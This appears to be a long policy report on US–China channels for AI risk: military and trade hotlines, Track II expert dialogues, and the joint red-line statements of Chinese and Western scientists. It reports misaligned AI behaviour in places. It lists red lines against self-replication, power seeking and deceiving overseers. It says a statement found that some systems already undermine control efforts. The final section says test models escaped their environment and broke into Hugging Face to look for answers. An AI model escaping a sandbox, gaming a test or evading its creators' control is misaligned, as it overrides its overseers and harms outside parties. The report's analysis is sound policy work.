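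On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with 24 crew aboard, made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American diplomats spent much of that day trying to reach someone in authority. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many Chinese officers, got his first meeting at the Foreign Ministry about twelve hours after the collision. China held the crew for eleven days. Chinese officials could hardly discuss the accident until their leaders had agreed on what had happened, and the leaders depended on reports from the military, whose own pilot had been involved.

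The two countries responded by adding more lines. Their defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, and in 2015 added written rules for using it in a crisis. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry refused, explaining a few days later that the use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a talk. Austin did not hold talks with a Chinese defence minister again until April 2024.

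In 2023 the equipment worked and the rules were in place, but China refused the call in protest, and no improvement to the line can prevent that. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to patrol close to China by making the patrols safer. That suspicion applies much less to AI accidents, because a warning about a runaway model doesn't make it easier to send ships or aircraft.

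The trade channel has a better but imperfect record. After China announced sweeping controls on its rare earth exports in October 2025, Greer said the Americans had immediately asked for a call and the Chinese had put it off. The two teams were negotiating again within about two weeks. That was quick by the standards of the military lines, but a similar delay would have given the model in Guizhou two weeks to spread.

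Calls have got through when neither side had a fresh grievance. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack, and Li took both calls. Satellite collision warnings are a closer comparison with the AI channel. The US military has for years warned China when Chinese satellites might hit something, and in 2015 the two countries set up a more direct link for such messages. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite, which he said it had never done before.

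These warnings work because they are technical, frequent and routine. One specialist sends another an orbit and a time, and nobody has to apologise or ask a minister for permission. An AI channel could work in much the same way if two technical offices exchanged written notices that required only an acknowledgement, but it would probably fail if each warning had to wait for Bessent to reach He Lifeng by phone.

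The closest precedent for the AI channel is less encouraging. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on regular ministerial talks about cybercrime and a hotline for urgent cases. Ministers had met three times by the end of 2016. Trump's first administration replaced the talks with a new dialogue, which held a single session on cybersecurity in October 2017 and then lapsed. The hotline had depended on officials who met regularly, and it lost its purpose when they stopped meeting. The incident channel would run the same risk if the November session of the AI Dialogue and those planned after it did not take place.

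The two militaries are also preparing their own memorandum on crisis communication, and neither government has explained how it will fit with the AI channel. If the escaped model entered a Chinese naval network instead of a hospital, American officials would have to decide whether to warn the trade negotiators, the military or both. The Chinese navy would be the first to notice the intrusion, and a warning passed on by the Commerce Ministry would probably reach it late.

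Regular tests would reveal many of these problems with little effort. American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour on the line their governments opened in 1963. If two named offices in Washington and Beijing exchanged even one timed test notice a month about an invented incident, each government would learn how long its own side takes to find the right person.

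## What have unofficial talks among policy and military experts produced?

Unofficial (Track II) talks have certainly produced two sets of definitions, many proposals and a few dozen specialists who know their counterparts. It is much harder to say whether they have had most of the influence that Track II groups hope for. Private experts were discussing a warning line for AI incidents before the two governments agreed to set one up, but that does not show that they caused the agreement. The best-documented group, run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), had met 14 times by June 2026.

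### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a July 2019 conference in Beijing, where CISS held a session on governing AI. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round took place in Beijing that October. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account on a panel of participants, which is transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said there had been much talk of an arms race at the time but very little contact between the governments. He wanted to start with two countries because he thought nuclear weapons norms had started that way and then spread.

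Fu's first American counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official for part of the Biden administration, later took over the American team. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, funded the talks.

The two teams said nothing in public for more than a year, until *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described three day-long rounds of talks, held in Beijing, in Munich and online. The teams had discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons, how much human oversight such weapons need, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data. They agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".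 This added few new commitments, since international law already applies to all weapons. The Chinese side also proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, which would have helped to show where a human is needed. Neither government appears to have taken up the proposal.

In the early rounds, the two teams exchanged written memos before meeting. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. He reasoned that a government whose rival seems unaware of these failures will expect the rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and will be tempted to skimp on its own testing to keep up. A Chinese memo describing the same failures weakens that argument for hurrying, at least among the people who get to read it.

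Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced short imaginary crises and later full games. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the system that failed was American or Chinese. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side, trying to stop an AI mistake in a conventional war from escalating. The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, and each learned from what the other worried about. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, recalled that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. That is encouraging, but officers under attack might choose differently from scholars who have no forces at risk.

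### The glossaries

The teams found they were using the same words to mean different things, so they formed a working group on terminology. It had six terms ready for the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024. That August, Brookings published the American list as *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and Tsinghua CISS published the Chinese list as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The teams did not try to write shared definitions. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five main nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

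The American entry for "autonomous weapon" follows a Pentagon directive in including any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can still override it. China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop. If diplomats agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" without noticing this difference, the Americans might think the ban covered a large class of weapons while the Chinese thought it covered almost none.

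The later entries deal more with risk. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the teams put forward 20 risk terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list counts an event as a "catastrophic risk" only if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population (nearly 70 million people in the United States) or make half of its infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. An incident channel with that threshold would go unused in almost any conceivable accident. The entry on loss of control would be more useful for such a channel because it sets no minimum level of harm.

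So far the governments don't seem to have used any of it. Their September 2026 agreement refers to "AI incidents" without defining the term. But the glossary helped keep the dialogue going. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined through the working group, said the teams could still talk about terminology when substantive discussion had become difficult.

### Proposals on nuclear command and military crises

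Members of both teams have also written about what the governments might promise after Lima. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military crisis involving AI into four phases: something sets it off, a machine acts, people or property are harmed, and the injured state responds. She suggests that the two countries first agree how to rank the dangers. They could rank them by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios they can foresee, or by how soon each technology will be ready. She concedes that nobody can estimate the probabilities and that no method is clearly best.

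Kahl's response in the same publication is more useful to a negotiator. He proposes a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, control and communications. The Lima statement does not cover such interference, because an AI system that blinded an early-warning satellite would not be deciding to use nuclear weapons, though it might convince the other side's leaders that an attack was coming. Kahl would also require a person to approve any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. He wants notice of exercises with drone swarms and agreed ways to verify that a voice or message on a crisis line is genuine. He admits that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that doesn't.

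The Chinese contributors are warier of technical fixes. Sun Chenghao of CISS argues that no risk ranking will bring stability without political trust. He also says that in many systems the human role has shrunk to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries go through nuclear decisions step by step and agree on red lines for particular steps. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to join the Lima principle, and suggests that Track II groups start work on extending it to other strategic weapons.

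### The 2023 company talks

Scientists and policy specialists from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere met Chinese experts from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works on conflicts in the Middle East, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

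The meetings stayed secret from the public until the *Financial Times* reported them in January 2024, though governments had known about them. Participants said they had discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*. They also discussed misuse and threats to society. They don't seem to have published a joint text.

No large Chinese AI company took part. DailyAI reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend. The absence of Chinese companies limited what the talks could achieve, because an Anthropic employee could explain what the company tests for and perhaps persuade colleagues to do more, while a Tsinghua professor could only pass on advice to Chinese developers. Trade secrets must also have narrowed the conversation, since a detailed account of how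 a model fails can help a competitor build a better one.

### How such a meeting works

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends inviting people who will engage constructively. This makes for a better meeting, but agreement among the participants is then weak evidence of what uninvited sceptics at home think. Most meetings follow some version of the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers may also keep the guest list secret. The guide advises them to find non-partisan funding, meet somewhere like Singapore or Switzerland, and split into small groups when the main one is stuck.

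The guide also recommends inviting other countries and avoiding military uses of AI, because people tend to treat national security as a contest. Brookings and CISS followed neither recommendation. Schneider's anonymous accidents were one way around this problem, and Meserole gives some of the credit to dinners and side conversations. Friendships from the first two rounds helped when the pandemic forced the teams to meet by video. Politics still interfered, and Xiao said that each new set of American sanctions made meeting harder.

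Less is publicly known about how the Chinese side prepares. CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, who hold their own meetings between rounds, so the Americans probably hear views that a Chinese group has already discussed. The Chinese authorities also have a say in who goes to meetings abroad. Scholars at state universities generally need their employer's permission, and the rules are stricter for military officers and former officials.

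Results reach officials mostly through former officials. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team who once worked in government, says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies" and rely on outsiders for them. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he adds that governments can pick up an idea or walk away with "total deniability".

They can also fail to pick up anything. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, says in the same conversation that the official Geneva meeting of 2024 was "shambolic" and that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then his unofficial dialogue had been running for four and a half years. Weeks before the meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* had described a considerable opportunity for the official and unofficial talks to inform each other. The unofficial talks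 evidently hadn't brought the two delegations to a common agenda.

### Kissinger, Allison and direct access to Xi

A few private visitors can take ideas directly to China's leader. Xi received Henry Kissinger, the 100-year-old former US secretary of state, in Beijing on 20 July 2023. The State Department said that he had gone "under his own volition", according to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's President Xi*. According to China-US Focus, Fu Ying recalled that Kissinger had already attended a round table on AI safety in Beijing in 2019 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

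That autumn, Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI in person around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit in November. Graham Allison is a Harvard political scientist who had long studied the risk of war between the United States and China. The presidents discussed AI at Woodside within weeks, but Jake Sullivan and Wang Yi had already been preparing those talks, so the article may only have added support for an existing plan. Kissinger and Allison also wanted the presidents to appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, but the presidents did not do so.

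Kissinger died two weeks after Woodside. Allison saw Wang Yi alone on 26 March 2024 and met Xi the next day with a group of American business executives. He said he was there in a "personal capacity". *Former HKS Dean Graham Allison Met With Chinese President Xi Jinping*, by Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu, reports that his assistant described the main purpose of the meeting with Wang as escaping "Thucydides's Trap". This is Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens a ruling one. Senior Chinese leaders received him again in December 2024 and June 2025. These visits are good evidence that Allison had access to China's leaders, but they don't show that he changed anyone's policy on AI.

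### Other dialogues

The Aspen Strategy Group, an American group of former officials and scholars, holds talks with the Communist Party's Central Party School, which trains senior cadres. They met in San Francisco on 7–9 November 2023, a week before the Woodside summit, and next in Beijing on 22–24 April 2024. The Beijing agenda included emerging technologies and nuclear policy, according to the Aspen Strategy Group's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue 2024* (2024). AI was one of many subjects, and the group's published summaries list topics but no proposals.

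By September 2026 the talks involved so many think tanks and universities that NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network. Experts told NPR that the two presidents had little chance of breaking the cycle of competition and mistrust. Six days later Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House, and their governments announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel. The experts may still be right about the mistrust, but they did not foresee how much the leaders would agree to.

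The incident channel also appears in earlier unofficial work. Xiao called for stronger US–China communication about major AI incidents in an article written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May and reprinted in the CISS collection in June. Other groups wanted the same thing, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the channel.

### Did the experts bring about the Lima statement?

The members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have a stronger claim to credit for the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons, and enough information is public to check that claim.

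| Date | Unofficial dialogue | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen report agreement on human oversight of AI weapons, with no separate point on nuclear launch | |
| 2022 | | The United States, Britain and France promise human control in nuclear decisions |
| By November 2023 | | Negotiations on the Lima sentence are under way, on Sullivan's account |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports a common understanding on nuclear use | |
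| 30 August 2024 | The glossaries appear | |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi make the statement in Lima |

By April 2024 the experts had agreed that humans must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is closer to the Lima sentence than to the broader Western promise of 2022, so the experts had settled on the narrow version at least seven months before the presidents did. But negotiators who wanted China's agreement would probably have cut the Western wording down to the same few words without the experts' help.

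Kahl may instead have brought the idea from the government to the experts. He was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published the American promise in its *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, and he joined the dialogue after leaving government.

Kahl told the 2025 panel that human control of nuclear launches had been an area of agreement in the dialogue and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and traced the progress to the glossary. But the glossary can't explain how the statement began, because the glossary came out eleven weeks before Lima and the governments had been negotiating since the previous year.

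Sullivan gives a rival account, saying that the sentence took more than a year of negotiation. China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would put some distance between China and Russia. Scholars could do very little about Russia. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments. He ran the official effort and would naturally see it as decisive, and he may not know what Chinese scholars were telling their own ministries.

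The American government almost certainly supplied the idea, since it had adopted a broader version in 2022 and was pressing others to follow. The dialogue may have made the idea easier for Beijing to accept, because well-connected Chinese experts could report that the narrow wording required China to give up nothing and would satisfy the Americans. No Chinese official seems to have said so. A dated memo from CISS to the Foreign Ministry would be far better evidence than anything now public.

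### Do the Chinese participants only repeat official positions?

Hass says he has met scepticism about Track II both inside and outside government. Analysts quoted in Shi's *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?* thought that unofficial talks were losing their appeal now that the two countries had no common rival. Another complaint is that Chinese scholars depend on the state and can only recite its views, which would make the private setting pointless. Guest and colleagues partly agree. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average and warn that this may limit what those participants can say.

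Some of the published work supports the critics. Much of Xiao's reply to Sisson is about American export controls and containment, and little of it is about Sisson's model. Fu's 2020 essay includes a list of Chinese government initiatives. Schneider also noticed an imbalance in the meetings. The Americans could freely discuss the Pentagon's policies on military AI because they had been published. The Chinese side had no comparable public documents, and a Chinese scholar who speculated about the army's plans would be taking a real risk.

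The organisers reply that they designed the method to deal with this. Schneider used imaginary crises to get both teams "out of our scripts", and Hass says the aim is to understand each side's view, not to find the lowest common denominator. Chinese members do disagree in public. On the 2025 panel, Lu said that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao answered that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided on the question. Sun's remarks on symbolic oversight and on the benefits of AI in nuclear systems are also franker than the Foreign Ministry's usual language.

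The reply is convincing on technical questions, which a Chinese expert can discuss freely at little risk. It is much weaker on export controls or the Chinese military's plans. Even on those subjects, a familiar statement can be informative when the speaker is close to a ministry, because a slight difference in wording may be the first sign that the ministry's position is changing.

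## What have American, Chinese and other scientists agreed about AI risk?

Leading AI scientists from China and the West have been more open than the policy experts, publishing five joint statements since 2023. They agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, that developers should have to show that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, and that countries should cooperate on safety even while they compete. Governments have since used some of the same language, but it is much harder to show that they took it from the scientists.

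### Who meets, and how they write a statement

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series whose founders are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed the second, third and fourth statements, as did Fu Ying and the Tsinghua public policy specialist Xue Lan. Bengio and Hinton, the two best-known Western participants, both work in Canada. The American signatories include Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

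The Safe AI Forum, led by Fynn Heide, now organises the meetings, usually with a local partner. They last two to four days. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that in Beijing the scientists discussed research and possible regulation on the first day and agreed a text by the end of it. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. In London in 2026 the participants drafted and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). That statement gives detailed advice on both computer security and biology, so someone had probably prepared a draft beforehand.

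Like the policy dialogues, IDAIS chooses its own participants, and a researcher who thinks extreme risks are far-fetched is unlikely to be invited or to come. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, who signed the first three statements, had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The statements therefore show that some eminent scientists in both countries share these fears, but not how common the fears are among the thousands of others who build AI systems.

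### Ditchley and Beijing

The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and published its statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit. The 19 signatories, listed in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), wrote that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Developers of frontier models would have to accept independent audits and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories also asked for red lines, with any system that crossed them shut down immediately, but they didn't say where the lines should be.

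American, Chinese and other scientists agreed on red lines for AI in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), sets out five red lines. The signatories called them a list to build on.

| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help |
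| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines |

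The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a model could cross them without ever misbehaving. The line on power seeking prohibits conduct, and the one on weapons mainly concerns what a model does for its users. A regulator would need different evidence for each. To find an ability, testers must try to elicit the most harmful behavior the model can produce, while they can detect conduct only if someone is monitoring the model when it happens.

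The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Each country would register large models and training runs and adopt the same basic requirements. International auditors would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would bear the burden of proving that their models were safe. These proposals go far beyond what the two governments have discussed.

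### Venice

In September 2024, the group met in Venice with the Berggruen Institute and worked out what governments would need in order to act on such lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities, and made three proposals.

The first concerns emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and agreeing on "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a planned response. They would also write a joint plan for a severe incident.

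Under the second proposal, the safety assurance framework, states would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Developers would need to do only limited testing unless a model crossed a threshold, in which case they would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent experts would audit the case, and a state could require their approval before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut down a model run in conditions the safety case didn't cover.

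The scientists also wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research on verification, so that states could check the claims developers, and eventually other states, made about their models. They wanted this work done around the world, because a government is unlikely to trust a method that only its rival has tested.

The Venice statement added much of what the Beijing statement lacked, most importantly a stage between "safe" and "forbidden" at which someone has to act. But nobody has yet shown how to write a quantitative safety case that most scientists would accept for a frontier model, so if governments had strictly enforced the proposal, it would have come close to a ban.

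### Shanghai and London

The scientists had previously treated deception as a future problem, but at their fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose founder signed the statement, wrote in a newsletter, *Special Edition*, that much of the text echoed earlier statements and that the main change was this sense of urgency.

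The scientists asked developers to evaluate frontier models before release, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and keep monitoring models after release. Outsiders would do some of the evaluation, according to an article on the Chinese web portal NetEase. The scientists asked governments to make these checks compulsory and agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. Developers and governments would both need to invest in systems that are safe by design, rather than relying on safeguards added later. The Shanghai red lines cover what an AI system must never do, whereas three of the five Beijing lines covered what it must never be able to do. The newer approach is somewhat weaker but probably sensible, because it is easier to train a model not to attack a bank than to build one that programs well but doesn't know how to attack a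 bank.

The newest statement, from a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, is mostly about misuse. Its signatories judged that individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, and that AI might soon help far more people to attempt biological attacks. They assigned the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later danger. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the text in Chinese and English.

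The London requests are also more practical. Governments and developers would together set thresholds for hacking ability, and a model that reached one would have to be tested and might be delayed. The scientists wanted a legal agreement to require this, not just voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair weaknesses before attackers found them. For biology, the scientists asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for research on removing dangerous material from training data. They stressed these measures for models with open weights, because a developer can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. Yao and Zhang's support for this emphasis is significant because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so China has more to lose from it.

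Unlike the earlier texts, the London statement doesn't use the term "red line" or call for a fixed share of research spending. Its focus on misuse by third parties is also closer to what the US and Chinese governments say they want to prevent together.

### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Two larger projects cover similar topics, but their requests to governments are more modest. More than 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical research, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. The priorities include assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and stopping those systems once they are running. Such research is easier to share because a better way of shutting down a model doesn't help anyone build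 a stronger one. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) goes further and sets out ten principles, including testing before deployment, the ability to interrupt a system, and human oversight.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and is closer to a scientific review. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The experts who wrote the report had full control of its content. They made no policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and this makes the report easier for a government to accept. China backed the 2026 edition but the United States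 declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post that criticises the American decision. Russell and other researchers in the United States contributed anyway.

IDAIS, Singapore and the report share too many people to count as three separate confirmations of the same view. Bengio chairs the report and helped found IDAIS. He also sits on the Singapore steering committee with Russell, Yao, Zhang, Xue, Song and Tegmark. The report is still the best evidence of wide agreement, because governments nominated its panel, which included people the IDAIS organisers might not have invited.

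### What changed in practice

The clearest result is joint writing. In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and Yao led 25 authors, including Zhang and Xue, in publishing "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* (Tsinghua University, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》*, 2024). Yao and Zeng also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* with American scientists. Testing a frontier model together would be a bigger step, but there seems to be no published case of an American and a Chinese institution doing so.

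Among Chinese developers, the closest match is a risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Like the Venice statement, it combines red lines with early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and the laboratory applied it to 18 leading models. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Shanghai statement the same week the framework was published, and one of them had also signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, and Western companies had similar frameworks by then. The laboratory may well have taken something from IDAIS, but it is unclear from the dates how much.

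The link to company commitments is weaker. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to set up safety teams and test their models under a scheme run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. CAICT released a revised version on 26 July 2025, and two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement at about the same time. The new version adds international cooperation and the prevention of risks in frontier AI, according to the text reproduced by Secrss, a Chinese security news site. It has five more signatories but no red lines or penalties. Concordia AI found that the companies did not define the frontier risks and disclosed only general information about their safety practices.

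Similar wording is poor evidence of influence, as China's national AI Safety Governance Framework shows. The state cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the first version in September 2024 and has updated it every year. The second version added a principle of preventing loss of control, which a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory called a "major leap", according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds a warning that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

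An IDAIS signatory could have written that warning. But Xinhua's official account, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the series as carrying out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and doesn't mention IDAIS. The phrase about keeping AI always under human control is older still. It appears in ethical norms issued in 2021 by a Chinese government expert committee that Xue chaired. He and other Chinese signatories may therefore have brought official ideas into IDAIS as much as they brought IDAIS's ideas to officials.

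The remedies also differ. TC260's framework has nothing like the Beijing proposal to shut unsafe countries out of world markets. It is guidance, not law, and TC260 describes promoting innovation as its first priority. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), expects regulators to use the framework as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years before the presidents agreed on the incident channel, but they wanted it to include many countries and be run by an international body. No public document connects their request to the channel.

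### The Chinese safety association

After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test AI models. China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several leading Chinese institutions introduced at a summit in France in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's economic planning agency, said publicly that the Chinese institutions had founded the association with government support. Concordia AI reports that no official had confirmed this before.

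The association shares people and institutions with IDAIS, including Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so it could be a useful place to take the scientists' proposals. It would also be an obvious partner for CAISI, the American testing body, if the AI Dialogue ever reached technical questions. But its Chinese name describes a research network, and it has no known power to demand access to a company's model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected that how the association handles domestic difficulties and geopolitical tension would influence discussion of frontier AI risks in China and abroad.

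Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that the World AI Cooperation Organization will replace the association as China's main body for AI safety work abroad. The organisation may well take over the diplomacy, but it would be an awkward partner for CAISI because American officials would be very unlikely to discuss the weaknesses of unreleased models with a body that includes Russia.

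### Objections to the statements

Critics can fairly say that the signatories have no power. A government can praise a statement and ignore it, and governments don't share the scientists' priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group in UN consultations on AI governance to rank help for developing countries first, while most other groups chose safety. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that all countries slow frontier AI development, the analyst Lian Jye Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Su calling AI a "core sovereignty capability".

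In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview about the 2026 report, Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks and that it was now up to policymakers to act. The scientists do have access to policymakers in China. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Political Bureau, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science. IDAIS reports talks with senior Chinese officials after two of its meetings but none in Washington. The lack of reported talks in Washington is a serious gap if the statements are meant to influence both governments.

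Another weakness is that the Beijing lines rely on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" without attaching a number to any of them. A company could argue for years that its model's help with a pathogen was not "substantial". The signatories knew this, and asked for methods to make the lines measurable before any model came near them. In Venice, the scientists added the idea of thresholds, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory tried to write some. But in London, two years after Beijing, the scientists were still asking governments and developers to set the levels. Publishing vague lines early was defensible, since precise ones might never have won agreement, but the delay in making them precise is now doing harm.

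Most leading developers are also missing. Senior people from Zhipu AI and ByteDance signed in Beijing, an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai, and a co-founder of the Chinese company Stepfun signed in Shanghai. The published lists for the first four statements include nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The signatories could not commit their employers. Still, the scientists took their proposals to company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and some of the absent Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed CAICT's commitments. But those commitments require much less, so they may mainly show how far the companies are willing to go.

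### Have models crossed the 2024 lines?

Models have probably crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which, read literally, rules out the ability to cause serious losses. The London signatories wrote that frontier systems can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. According to 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to look for the answers. Nobody had told them to, and they did little harm, but a model that can break into a technology company by itself very likely has the ability to cause serious losses.

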